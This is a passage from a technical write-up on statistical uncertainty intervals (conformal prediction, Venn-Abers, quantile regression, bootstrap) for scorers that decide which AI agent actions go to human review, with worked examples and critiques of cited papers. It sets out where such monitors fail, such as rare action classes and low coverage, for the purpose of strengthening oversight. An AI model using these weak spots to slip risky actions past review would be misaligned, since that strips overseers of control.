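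Whether an overseer benefits depends on how the scorer describes an action. Many descriptions repeat exactly if they are a short list of yes/no features, such as "irreversible" and "touches sensitive data", but almost none do if they contain the full text of a command with its conversation history.

Another option is to assume that similar actions have similar risks. If the risk changes no faster than a known rate across d numerical features, averaging over neighbouring cases with n labels gives intervals whose width shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)). With nine features, the number of inputs in NEXUS, halving the width takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as many labels. The assumption is also doubtful for computer commands, where changing one character can turn a command that deletes a temporary folder into one that deletes a whole disk. A parametric model such as logistic regression gives much narrower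 intervals, but their coverage depends on the model being right.

Measuring harm on a scale doesn't avoid the problem if the target is an average. Lee and Barber show that covering the expected value of any quantity between 0 and 1 is as hard as covering a probability. If the quantity has no upper limit, as with financial loss, an interval guaranteed to cover the mean for every distribution must have infinite average width, because a rare, enormous loss could be absent from all the labelled cases and still determine the mean.

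### Intervals from a calibration curve

The practical substitute is a confidence interval for the harm rate among cases with the same score. A calibration curve plots that rate against the score, and the uncertainty around the curve gives an interval at each score. Riley and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts breast cancer recurrence within five years, tested on new patients. For patients with a predicted risk of 0.8, the 95% interval for the actual risk ran from 0.78 to 1.00. For those with a predicted risk of 0.2, it ran from about 0.25 to 0.45, entirely above the prediction.

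Riley and colleagues say that a score could fall outside its interval by chance or because the model is miscalibrated for the new patients. For routing, it matters whether the score is below or above the interval. If the review threshold is 0.25, a rule that uses only the score would clear every case scored 0.2, even though the whole interval lies at or above the threshold.

Using the score in place of the full features doesn't remove Barber's difficulty by itself. If scores vary continuously, almost no two cases share one, and Gupta and colleagues proved that the same impossibility applies. Platt scaling has no such guarantee either, because it gives each raw score its own probability and so pools no cases. They recommend dividing the scores into bins and estimating one harm rate per bin. If a bin has N labelled cases and an observed harm rate p, then with B bins the true rates all lie within

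√( 2p(1−p)·ln(3B/α) / N ) + 3·ln(3B/α) / N

of the observed ones, with probability at least 1 − α. (Venn-Abers prediction, a relative of conformal prediction, also pools cases by score.)

If class A, with its 400 labels, were one of ten bins, this formula would give it a 90% interval of 0.01 to 0.19. The Wilson interval was 0.07 to 0.13 at a nominal 95%. The formula's interval is wider because its guarantee holds for all ten bins at once and doesn't rely on an approximation.

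*Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) avoids bins by assuming only that a higher score never means a lower risk, which excludes the jagged second world in Barber's proof. Under this assumption, the number of harms in any run of neighbouring scores gives an upper limit for the risk at the run's lowest score and a lower limit for the risk at its highest. The paper combines the limits from every possible run into a band that contains the entire risk curve with a chosen probability. The band is narrower where risks are close to 0 or 1, which suits rare harms, but it needs at least 5,000 observations to be narrow enough to be useful.

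All these intervals describe a group average. If a scorer gives classes A and B the same score, they share one point on the curve, so class B's interval would be about as narrow as class A's, although only ten of the 410 labels come from class B. Riley and colleagues suggest separate curves for subgroups as a partial remedy, but warn that their intervals may be wide unless the dataset is very large. Estimating class B separately would make its interval much wider again.

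### One action, several risks

Splitting cases into subgroups raises the question of where to stop. Suppose the overseer's records contain 1,000 deletions, of which 30 were harmful, and 500 commands on remote servers, of which 60 were harmful. They also contain five remote deletions that followed a vague request, of which two were harmful. The branch deletion belongs to all three groups:

| Group | Harm rate | 95% Wilson interval |
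|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Commands on remote servers | 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| Remote deletions after a vague request | 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.77 |

Each interval can be correct for its own group. With a threshold of 0.20, a rule based on the point estimate clears the action if the overseer uses either of the two large groups, but sends it to review if the overseer uses the small one.

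Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. *On Individual Risk* (2014) illustrates it with Sam, whose risk of dying in the next 12 months depends on which of Sam's characteristics the calculation includes. The problem also affects π(x), because x contains only the features that someone chose to record. In *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, Stern (2010) found that valid methods using different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks, and argued that there is no unique way to distribute risk among the members of a population.

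Models that use the same features can also disagree. Barreñada and colleagues kept the same six predictors of ovarian cancer and varied the type of model, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the training data. They drew 100 random training samples for each of the 594 combinations and applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 patients. Even with 10,000 training cases per model, the middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates spanned 0.39 on average. When only the random sample varied, the span was 0.04, and an ordinary confidence interval reflects only this smaller variation.

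*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that nobody can measure an individual probability, but data can refute a model whose predictions for a large group don't match the group's observed rate. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference-class problem isn't a problem, since one can choose a method that guarantees calibration on the sets of interest.

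An overseer can follow that advice by naming the groups that matter, such as irreversible actions, and checking the harm rate in each. The advice is less helpful when an action belongs to several groups or when the most relevant group is small. The branch deletion most resembles the five remote deletions that followed a vague request, and five labels are too few to show whether its risk is above or below the threshold.

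## Conformal prediction intervals

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the size of the scorer's past errors. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s. It works with any scorer, even an inaccurate one, and needs no assumption about how severity varies between actions. Barber's impossibility theorem doesn't rule it out, because the interval is meant to contain the rating a reviewer would give, which the overseer can observe, rather than a hidden probability.

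### A worked example on the severity scale

Suppose a scorer predicts the severity rating, from 1 to 5, that a human reviewer would give an action. The scorer can output fractions such as 2.6. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method, divides the labelled actions into a training set and a calibration set. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the steps:

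1. Train the scorer on the training set only.
2. For each of the n calibration actions, calculate the residual, |rating − score|.
3. Sort the residuals and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the margin q. Here α is the acceptable share of misses, and the half-brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new action with score s, output the interval from s − q to s + q.

With 99 calibration actions and α = 0.1, the formula gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest residual. If that residual is 1.2, a new action with a score of 2.6 gets an interval from 1.4 to 3.8.

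*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) includes a short proof that such intervals have the stated coverage. Imagine adding the new action's residual to the other 99. If the actions are exchangeable, the new residual is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the true rating whenever the new residual is no larger than q, which means that it ranks among the 90 smallest. The probability of that is 90/100. In general,

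P(the interval contains the rating) ≥ ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

This argument holds even if the scorer is inaccurate, although a poor scorer has large residuals and therefore wide intervals. The scorer must not have been trained on the calibration actions, because that training would make its residuals on them too small. The argument also fails if the agents or their users change after calibration, because old and new actions are then no longer exchangeable.

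The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the overseer might have drawn, so coverage on future actions can be higher or lower for any one set. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with 99 independent draws and no ties, coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The overseer therefore has a 46% chance of getting coverage below 90% and a 6% chance of getting coverage below 85%. Using the 95th smallest residual instead of the 90th lowers the chance of coverage below 90% to 2.5%, but widens the intervals. With 999 calibration actions, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

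### The upper bound that routing needs

Suppose the overseer wants a person to review every action that deserves a rating of 4 or 5. An interval that is too low can let a severe action through, while one that is too high only causes an unnecessary review. The two-sided guarantee limits only the combined rate of these errors. If the scorer tends to underrate severity, all of the permitted 10% of misses could be actions that deserve a rating above the interval.

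In *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, Cuonzo and Deliu (2026) calculate the lower and upper bounds separately, each with its own error rate, and combine them into one interval. In their simulations, this controlled the errors on each side better than standard intervals did, which mattered most for skewed data. Severity ratings are probably skewed if most actions are harmless.

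A router needs only the upper bound. The overseer keeps the sign of each residual, rating − score, and again takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest. Adding it to the score gives an upper bound U, and the rank argument shows that

P(rating > U) ≤ α.

If the 90th smallest signed residual is 0.9, an action with a score of 2.6 has an upper bound of 3.5. This is lower than the two-sided interval's upper bound of 3.8, because the whole 10% error allowance now applies to one side. If the scorer usually overrates severity, the margin can be negative, which puts the bound below the score.

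Like the coverage of a yes/no prediction set, this guarantee does not limit the miss rate. If the router clears every action whose upper bound is below 4, then on average at most 10% of all actions are both severe and cleared. If only 5% of actions are severe, that could be all of them. (Conformal risk control, an extension of the method, can limit the miss rate directly.)

### Constant width and scaled residuals

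The basic method adds the same margin to every score, so an upper-bound rule with a threshold of 4 and a margin of 0.9 sends an action to review when

score + 0.9 ≥ 4, or score ≥ 3.1.

If every interval has the same width, sending actions to review based on their upper bounds is equivalent to using their scores with a lower threshold. The calibration data determine how far to lower the threshold, which is better than guessing, but the interval doesn't help the router distinguish a well-understood action from an unfamiliar one. If reviewers have time for only 50 actions a day, they will see the same 50 whether the router ranks actions by upper bound or by score.

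To get intervals of different widths, the overseer can divide each residual by an estimate of how large the error is likely to be for that action. This estimate, σ̂(x), can come from a second model that learns from the training set to predict the size of the scorer's errors. The conformal steps are otherwise the same, and the two-sided interval becomes

score ± q·σ̂(x),

where q is now the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest scaled residual. For an upper bound, the overseer again keeps the signs. Suppose that the 90th smallest signed and scaled residual is 1.5:

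| | Routine edit | Unusual deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Severity score | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Estimated error size, σ̂(x) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Upper bound with a constant margin of 0.9 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Upper bound with a scaled margin | 3.6 | 4.1 |

The router clears both actions with a constant margin, but with a scaled margin it sends the deletion to review and clears the edit, even though the edit has the higher score.

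The coverage guarantee holds however bad σ̂(x) is, so correct coverage doesn't show that the interval widths are informative. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that even intervals based on random noise can be valid, though useless. If σ̂(x) were noise, an upper-bound rule would send some actions to review at random. The estimate σ̂(x) is also likely to be least reliable for unusual actions, because the second model has few examples of them to learn from.

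Nor does a wide interval always mean that the overseer lacks data, because prediction intervals, like prediction sets, also reflect aleatoric uncertainty.

Scaled intervals still extend equally far above and below the score. Conformalised quantile regression (CQR) removes that restriction by starting from estimated quantiles of the rating.

### Average coverage and coverage of rare cases

Suppose that intervals contain the true rating for 95% of common actions but for only 45% of a rare type that makes up a tenth of the total. The average coverage is

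0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

The method has met its guarantee, and an overseer who checks only the overall figure will see nothing wrong. A constant margin easily produces this pattern because it is too large where the scorer is accurate and too small where it isn't.

90% coverage for every individual action, which statisticians call conditional coverage, would be better. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution if exact cases never recur. Like Barber's proof, theirs compares two worlds that we can't distinguish using the data. For any action x and any rating y, the second world is the same as the first, except that the next action has a one-in-a-billion chance of being exactly x, in which case its rating is always y. To have conditional coverage in the second world, the method's interval for x must contain y at least 90% of the time.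 The method produces essentially the same interval in the first world, so there too the interval must contain y about 90% of the time, whichever rating y is.

Since this holds for every y, the interval for x must contain each of the five ratings with probability of about 90% or more. A method that ignored the data and output the whole scale 90% of the time, and an empty set otherwise, would do just as well.

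Conditional coverage is possible for groups. The overseer defines the groups before looking at the calibration data, then calculates a separate margin from each group's residuals. The rank argument applies within every group, so each has at least 90% coverage on average.

The drawback is that every group needs its own labels. At the 90% level, a group needs at least nine. With eight, the margin would have to be the ninth smallest residual, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to cover the whole scale. Suppose reviewers had rated the severity of the labelled actions in classes A and B. For class A, the margin would be the 361st smallest of 400 residuals. For class B, it would be the largest of ten, so a single odd rating could determine the width of every interval in the class. Even with the largest residual as the margin, there is an 11% chance that the coverage of future class B actions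 is below 80%.

An overseer who can't say in advance which groups matter could raise the overall coverage level to 99%. On average, at most 1% of actions would then fall outside their intervals. Even if all of those belonged to one group that made up a tenth of the actions, that group's coverage would still be 90%. A 99% level requires at least 99 labels, and with exactly 99, the margin for every action is the largest residual in the calibration set.

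### Measured widths for language-model judges

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* shows how wide such intervals are in practice. Its three judges were GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They rated 1,600 summaries on four qualities and about 200 pieces of written reasoning from each of four datasets. Most of the interval methods used as input the logits (the raw values behind a model's probabilities) that the judge assigned to each rating from 1 to 5. Half of each dataset was used for calibration and half for testing, and the results are averages over 30 random splits.

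These are some results for GPT-4o mini, with a target of 90%. Consistency is a rating of how well a summary agrees with its source, and CosmosQA is a dataset of reading-comprehension questions. The full scale has a width of 4.

| Method | Width, consistency | Coverage, consistency | Width, CosmosQA | Coverage, CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2CCP (treats the rating as a classification problem) | 0.69 | 90.9% | 2.96 | 85.9% |
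| CQR | 1.15 | 94.2% | 3.53 | 95.3% |
| CHR (estimates quantiles from histograms) | 0.67 | 89.0% | 2.54 | 73.1% |

An interval of width 0.69 usually narrows the rating to one or two whole numbers, which is precise enough for routing. The CQR intervals for CosmosQA reach their target coverage but span almost the whole scale, so an upper-bound rule based on them would send nearly every case to human review.

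The low coverage in the last column is harder to explain. The paper suggests that the reasoning datasets were too small for good calibration, but the conformal guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size. Coverage varies more between splits when the set is small, but the average should still be at least 90%, and chance should move an average over 30 splits by only about one point. A figure of 73% therefore suggests a departure from the split conformal procedure. Most of these methods also have to fit a model to the human ratings, and one possible cause is that the same ratings were used for fitting and calibration, which would make the residuals too small. The paper found that R2CCP's coverage rose towards 90% as the calibration set grew, which fits this explanation because overfitting usually declines with more data.

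Part of the shortfall came from intervals that ended just short of the true rating. Moving the ends to nearby permitted ratings raised R2CCP's coverage on CosmosQA to 89.5% with almost no change in average width, but CHR still reached only 82.5%. Even after this adjustment, one method designed for ordered categories covered only 14% of the fluency ratings with GPT-4o mini as the judge. An overseer should measure coverage on fresh labels, even when a method's coverage has been proven mathematically.

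The paper also tested the midpoint of the R2CCP interval as a point estimate. GPT-4o mini's own fluency ratings were off by 1.98 points on average, compared with 0.49 for the midpoints. The comparison favours the midpoints because R2CCP, unlike the raw judge, had learned from human ratings, but it shows that labels collected for an interval can also correct a biased score. Giving the judge its interval and asking for a new rating was less successful, because the judge sometimes kept a rating outside the interval.

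### Combining several judges

Liu tested whether a merged interval from the same three judges is more reliable. Each judge's interval is calibrated on 40% of the data, another 10% sets the final margin, and the remaining 50% is for testing. For each action in the 10% set, Liu calculates how far the human rating y lies outside the merged interval from L to U,

max(L − y, y − U),

which is negative if the rating is inside. The conformal quantile of these distances becomes the margin on both sides. Because this last step is ordinary split conformal prediction, the final interval should have at least 90% coverage, however poor the three original intervals are.

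The reported results don't match that guarantee. With CHR, the merged intervals for CosmosQA covered only 74.0% of the ratings. Liu presents this as an improvement over the weakest single judge's 72.7%, but the DeepSeek model alone reached 76.5%. Most of the merged results are close to the plain average of the three single-judge results. For example, the single-judge widths for CQR on consistency were 1.15, 1.16 and 0.98, which average 1.10, and the merged width was 1.09. The single-judge figures also match those in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, although that paper calibrated on 50% of the data. These experiments therefore give little reason to think merging improves coverage.

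Averaging the endpoints can also hide strong disagreement between judges, even though such disagreement is a good reason to ask a person. Suppose one judge gives an interval from 1 to 2 and another, with equal weight, gives one from 4 to 5. The average runs from 2.5 to 3.5, as wide as if the judges had agreed. The final margin doesn't reflect the disagreement either, because it is the same for every action. An overseer could instead use the spread of the judges' ratings as σ̂(x) in a scaled interval.

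### Venn-Abers prediction for yes/no harms

When the label is only harm or no harm, a conformal set is usually too crude for routing. *Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) describes Venn-Abers prediction, a related method that outputs two probabilities of harm. It uses isotonic regression, which fits a step function to the labels so that a higher score never gets a lower harm rate. The height of each step is the share of harmful cases among the cases it covers.

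The method first adds a new action to the calibration set with the label "no harm", fits the staircase and reads off the action's harm rate, p₀. It then changes the label to "harm", refits the staircase and reads off p₁. The original version also retrains the scorer for each label. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) introduced a faster version that keeps the scorer fixed. *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) applies the method to language models' answers to yes-or-no questions.

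If every action has the same score, the staircase has a single step. With k harmful cases among n labels, the two probabilities are then

p₀ = k/(n + 1) and p₁ = (k + 1)/(n + 1).

For class B, with one harmful case in 10, p₀ is 0.09 and p₁ is 0.18. For class A, with 40 harmful cases in 400, both round to 0.10. The gap between p₀ and p₁ measures how much one extra label could change the estimate. It equals 1/(n + 1), so it is about 36 times as large for class B as for class A.

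One of the two probabilities is guaranteed to be perfectly calibrated, namely p₁ if the action proves harmful and p₀ if it doesn't. To see why in the one-step case, suppose that m of the 11 actions, the ten labelled ones and the new one, are harmful. If the new action is harmful, then k = m − 1 and p₁ = m/11. If it is harmless, then k = m and p₀ = m/11. Either way, the probability that matches the outcome is m/11. Because the 11 actions are exchangeable, this is also the chance that the new action is one of the m harmful ones.

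The overseer doesn't know the outcome when routing the action, and so can't tell whether p₀ or p₁ is the calibrated probability, as *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022) acknowledges. It is easier to use a weaker consequence, that over many actions and calibration sets, the overall harm rate lies between the average of p₀ and the average of p₁.

The method does not guarantee that the true probability of harm lies between p₀ and p₁. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes the interval as "guaranteed to contain the true probability", but class B is a counterexample. If its true harm rate is 0.30, the interval contains that rate only when exactly three of the ten labelled actions are harmful, which happens 27% of the time.

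With the review threshold of 0.20, an upper-bound rule clears class B if it uses p₁ (0.18) but sends it to review if it uses the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval (0.40). An overseer who wants protection against an underestimated harm rate should not treat p₁ as an upper confidence limit.

For a decision based on average loss, a common way to merge the two probabilities is

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

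In the one-step case this equals (k + 1)/(n + 2), or 0.167 for class B, the same mean harm rate as in the cost model. Vovk and Petej advise keeping the gap after merging because it carries information about the uncertainty.

With a fixed scorer, however, the gap has the same weakness as an interval from a calibration curve. If classes A and B share a score and a calibration set, a class B action gets a gap of 1/411, rather than the 1/11 it would get if the overseer ran the method separately for class B.

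## Quantile regression intervals

Quantile regression trains a model to predict the ends of the interval, whereas split conformal prediction adds a margin to a single score. The 0.95 quantile of an action's severity is the lowest value that the rating has at least a 95% chance of falling at or below, so a router can use it directly as an upper bound.

### The pinball loss

A model that minimises squared errors learns the mean outcome. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, showed that a linear model can learn a quantile in much the same way if the loss treats overestimates and underestimates differently. This is now known as the pinball loss. For an outcome y, a prediction q and a quantile level τ, it is

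τ·(y − q) if y > q, and (1 − τ)·(q − y) otherwise.

At the 0.95 quantile, a prediction 1 too low adds 0.95 to the loss, while a prediction 1 too high adds only 0.05. At the 0.5 quantile, both errors add the same amount, and the model learns the median.

Suppose a model is trained to predict the 95th percentile of the financial loss from an agent's actions, and 8 out of 100 similar actions lose more than it predicts. Raising the prediction by a dollar lowers the pinball loss by 8 × 0.95 = 7.6 on those actions and raises it by 92 × 0.05 = 4.6 on the others, so training pushes the prediction up. The two effects balance, at 4.75 each, when 5 actions lose more than the prediction and 95 lose less. Training requires only the actual loss from each action, so nobody has to observe a quantile.

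Fitting the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles gives a 90% interval. Its width can vary from case to case, and it can extend further above the typical outcome than below it. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model with 7 billion parameters to read a product description and output 200 quantiles of the price. The predicted ranges were narrow for standardised products and wider for those whose prices vary more. The predicted median had an average error of 16.9% on Amazon products, compared with 20.8% for the same model trained to output one number. The quantile model was trained on 500,000 products, far more examples than most overseers will have of harmful actions.

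The labels determine which quantile the model learns. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each label is the median of several outcomes, the pinball loss recovers the spread of those medians, which is too narrow. If one reviewer in ten would rate an action 5 and the rest would rate it 2, the 0.95 quantile of a single rating is 5. But the median of three independent ratings is 5 only 2.8% of the time, so its 0.95 quantile is 2. An overseer who wants to know how severely a single reviewer might rate an action therefore needs a model trained on individual ratings.

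### Yes/no harm and graded harm

If harm is coded as 1 and no harm as 0, the 0.95 quantile of the outcome is 0 when the risk of harm is at most 0.05 and 1 otherwise, so it is 0 for an action with a risk of 0.04 and 1 for an action with a risk of 0.06. Sending every action with a quantile of 1 to review is therefore the same as using a point rule with a threshold of 0.05. The quantile also doesn't distinguish a risk of 0.06 from one of 0.90.

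The pinball loss leads to the same threshold. Predicting 0 for a harmful action gives a loss of 0.95 and predicting 1 for a harmless one gives a loss of 0.05, so predicting 1 has the lower expected loss whenever the risk exceeds 0.05. The 0.80 quantile would reproduce the cost model's 0.20 threshold, because its losses of 0.80 and 0.20 have the same ratio of 4 as in that model.

*Smoothed quantile regression processes for binary response models* (Volgushev, 2013) shows that fitting many quantile levels can recover the probability of a binary outcome. If an action's quantile is 0 at the 0.93 level and 1 at the 0.94 level, its risk is between 0.06 and 0.07. This method can avoid some of the assumptions of a logistic model, but it still only estimates one probability and doesn't account for how few labels the estimate is based on.

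Graded severity and monetary loss suit quantile regression better than yes/no outcomes do, because their quantiles can take more than two values. If the review threshold is a rating of 4, the true 0.95 quantile reaches it exactly when the chance of a 4 or 5 is above 5%. A yes/no model trained on that threshold could make the same decision, but the quantile also shows the reviewer how severe the outcome could plausibly be, and the operator can lower the threshold to 3 without retraining.

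A quantile doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are. Suppose one action has a 4% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing, while another always loses $500. Their 0.95 quantiles of loss are $0 and $500, so a router that uses this quantile would rank the second action as riskier. But the first action's expected loss is $40,000, 80 times that of the second. An overseer who wants to minimise average loss needs the mean as well.

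### Bounds that are too low

A fitted 0.95 quantile usually covers less than 95% of new outcomes, even when the model has the right form. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved this for linear models with normally distributed inputs. With d inputs and n training cases, where d/n is small, a quantile fitted at level τ above 0.5 has a coverage of roughly

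τ − (τ − 0.5)·d/n.

With ten training cases per input, an estimated 0.95 quantile covers about 90.5% of outcomes, so about 9.5% exceed the bound instead of the intended 5%. A model with nine inputs and 240 training plans, as in NEXUS, would cover about 93.3%.

The bias arises because errors in the fitted coefficients make the bound too high for some cases and too low for others, and the low bounds lose more coverage than the high bounds gain. If outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the correct bound by 0.5 increases coverage from 95% to 98.4%, but lowering it by 0.5 reduces coverage to 87.4%, so the average is 92.9%.

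More inputs make the problem worse. *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) reports simulations with 300 training cases and 90 inputs, in which a bound meant to miss 10% of outcomes missed more than 20%. Bai and colleagues also analysed a linear model that can fit every training label exactly because it has many more inputs than training cases. Its coverage is close to 50%, whatever quantile the overseer chooses.

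Extreme quantiles are even harder to estimate. Of 1,000 labelled actions, about 50 have outcomes above the true 0.95 quantile, but only about ten above the 0.99 quantile and one above the 0.999 quantile. The model has to learn from these few cases how the bound changes with the type of action. Conformal calibration can't make up for the shortage of data. With 500 calibration cases and a 99.9% coverage target, it gives an infinite upper bound on a financial loss.

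*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) addresses this problem for flood forecasts. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the tail of a distribution, to the largest calibration errors and uses it to extrapolate beyond the data. This gives a finite bound, but its coverage depends on how well the fitted tail describes losses larger than any in the calibration set. Relying on that fit is risky for AI agents, whose worst possible action may have little in common with the actions already recorded.

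### Quantile crossing

When a model fits two quantiles separately, nothing forces the lower one to stay below the upper one. Suppose the fitted quantiles of severity for a plan with k steps are 1.0 + 0.3k and 3.0 + 0.1k, and that most of the training plans had five steps or fewer:

| Steps in the plan | Fitted 0.05 quantile | Fitted 0.95 quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
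| 8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 12 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

At 12 steps, the quantiles have crossed, so there is no valid interval. Swapping the two ends gives an interval from 4.2 to 4.6, which looks very precise for a plan unlike any in the training data. The interval at eight steps is just as narrow, but the quantiles haven't crossed there, so the overseer doesn't get that warning. Quantile regression estimates the spread of outcomes and doesn't automatically widen the interval where training cases are scarce. An overseer could send crossed cases to review, but needs a separate check for unfamiliar ones.

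Crossing is rare when the two quantile levels are far apart. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, found that the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles of their neural networks very rarely crossed. Quantile regression forests, which estimate every quantile from one set of decision trees, avoid crossing entirely.

### Conformalised quantile regression

Romano and colleagues designed conformalised quantile regression (CQR) to correct the coverage of fitted quantiles. It has four steps:

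1. Fit a lower quantile L(x) and an upper quantile U(x) on the training set.
2. For each of the n calibration actions, with rating y, calculate max(L(x) − y, y − U(x)).
3. Take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these values as the correction c.
4. For a new action, output the interval from L(x) − c to U(x) + c.

The value in step 2 is positive when the rating is outside the fitted interval and negative when it is inside. For a fitted interval from 1.8 to 3.0, a rating of 4 gives 1.0 and a rating of 2 gives −0.2. A correction of 0.4 widens the interval to 1.4 to 3.4. The correction can be negative if the fitted intervals were too wide, and a correction of −0.2 would narrow this interval to 2.0 to 2.8. The rank argument for split conformal prediction also applies here, so average coverage is at least 90% when α = 0.1, however poor the fitted quantiles are.

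Romano and colleagues compared the methods on 11 datasets with a 90% target, using neural networks and rescaling each outcome by its average size:

| Method | Average width | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant margin | 2.16 | 89.9% |
| Conformal, scaled residuals | 1.81 | 90.0% |
| Quantile regression, uncorrected | 1.49 | 88.5% |
| CQR | 1.40 | 90.1% |

CQR did better than scaled residuals partly because scaled residuals rely on a model of error size fitted to training residuals, which are too small when the scorer has overfitted. CQR also produced narrower intervals than uncorrected quantile regression, despite covering more outcomes. Romano and colleagues suggest this is because the correction can shrink intervals that are too wide, and because they could tune the quantile levels without losing the coverage guarantee.

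If routing requires only an upper bound, the model can fit U(x) alone, with y − U(x) used in step 2. Like a constant conformal margin, the correction then moves the cut-off without changing how the actions are ranked. When reviewers' time is limited, which cases they review therefore depends entirely on how well the model learned the quantile.

CQR also needs labels for calibration that could otherwise be used to train the model. Gibbs and colleagues avoid this by estimating how well the model would cover each training case if it were fitted without that case. They use the estimates to raise the fitted quantile level or shift the bound. For linear models, a mathematical shortcut gives all the estimates in about the time one fit takes. When there was more than about one input for every ten cases, though, neither adjustment was enough unless they also penalised large coefficients.

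### Coverage within groups

The correction fixes average coverage, but it adjusts every action's interval by the same amount. For example, if unusual actions make up a tenth of the total, and the fitted intervals contain the true rating for 92% of routine actions but only 60% of unusual ones, a small correction can bring average coverage to 90% and still leave the true rating outside the interval for more than a third of the unusual actions.

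Calibrating each group separately fixes this for groups that the overseer can name and has enough labels for. *With Malice Towards None* (2019) tested separate calibration on data about white and non-white people. It gave 90% coverage in both groups, whereas a standard conformal method covered too few outcomes in the white group and too many in the non-white group. CQR with a single correction covered both groups equally, though this was not guaranteed. The intervals were shorter when one model was trained on both groups and only the calibration was separate. An overseer with few examples of an unusual action could likewise pool some of them with other examples for training and keep the rest for calibration.

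*Colorful Pinball* (2025) tries to improve coverage for individual cases by weighting the pinball loss by the density of outcomes during training. It uses these weights because the same error in a bound changes coverage more where outcomes are tightly packed.

### Quantiles from language-model scores

Several recent papers apply these methods to language models that act as judges. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, CQR reached its coverage target, but its intervals spanned most of the scale on reasoning tasks. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, found a more extreme case with models that rate answers to questions about images. They used 5,717 answers, each rated from 1 to 5 by one person. The inputs to CQR were the log-probabilities that the judge assigned to the five possible ratings.

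With LLaVA-Critic-7B, a small open model, as the judge, the CQR intervals had an average width of 3.95 out of a possible 4. After rounding to whole ratings, every interval ran from 1 to 5, so an upper-bound rule would send every case to review. A constant margin gave narrower intervals, with a width of 3.23. Kumar and colleagues explain that the log-probabilities were weak predictors of the human ratings, so the fitted quantiles produce uniformly wide intervals.

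The correction should have narrowed those intervals, since they covered 99.6% of ratings against a target of 90%, but ties probably prevented it. If the fitted interval is 1 to 5 for almost every case, a human rating of 1 or 5 falls on an endpoint and gives a value of 0 in step 2, while the other ratings give negative values. If more than 10% of the ratings are 1s or 5s, the correction is 0 and the intervals don't change.

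Better labels and an easier task narrowed the intervals far more than changing the method did. R2CCP's intervals had a width of 3.05 on the same data. Its intervals for the same judge were 4.5 times narrower on a captioning benchmark that combined scores from several annotators.

*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) uses the pinball loss to train probes that predict the quantiles of the numbers a language model would output if asked repeatedly. The probes are small models that take the language model's internal state as input. This takes less compute than generating many answers, but the interval describes how much the model's answers vary, not how far they are from the truth. A judge that always rates a dangerous command 2 would get a very narrow interval around 2, even if every human reviewer would rate the command 5.

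## Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, measures how much a risk score depends on the particular cases the overseer happened to label. The interval is wide if another sample of the same size could easily have produced a very different score. Quantile regression instead estimates how much outcomes vary, so it can give a narrow interval for a kind of action that hardly appears in the training data.

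### Resampling and refitting

An overseer can't collect a thousand fresh datasets to see how the score changes. The bootstrap therefore treats the labelled cases as a stand-in for the population and draws new datasets from them:

1. Draw n cases at random from the n labelled cases, putting each one back before the next draw. Some cases appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. Repeat the whole fitting process on the new dataset, including any selection of inputs, tuning and calibration.
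3. Score the new action with the refitted scorer.
4. Do this 1,000 times or more and sort the scores. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. If a developer tried 30 inputs and kept the best nine, every refit must start from all 30, because a different sample might have led the developer to keep different inputs. Riley and colleagues cite the bootstrap's ability to include this selection step, and to work with any type of model, as advantages.

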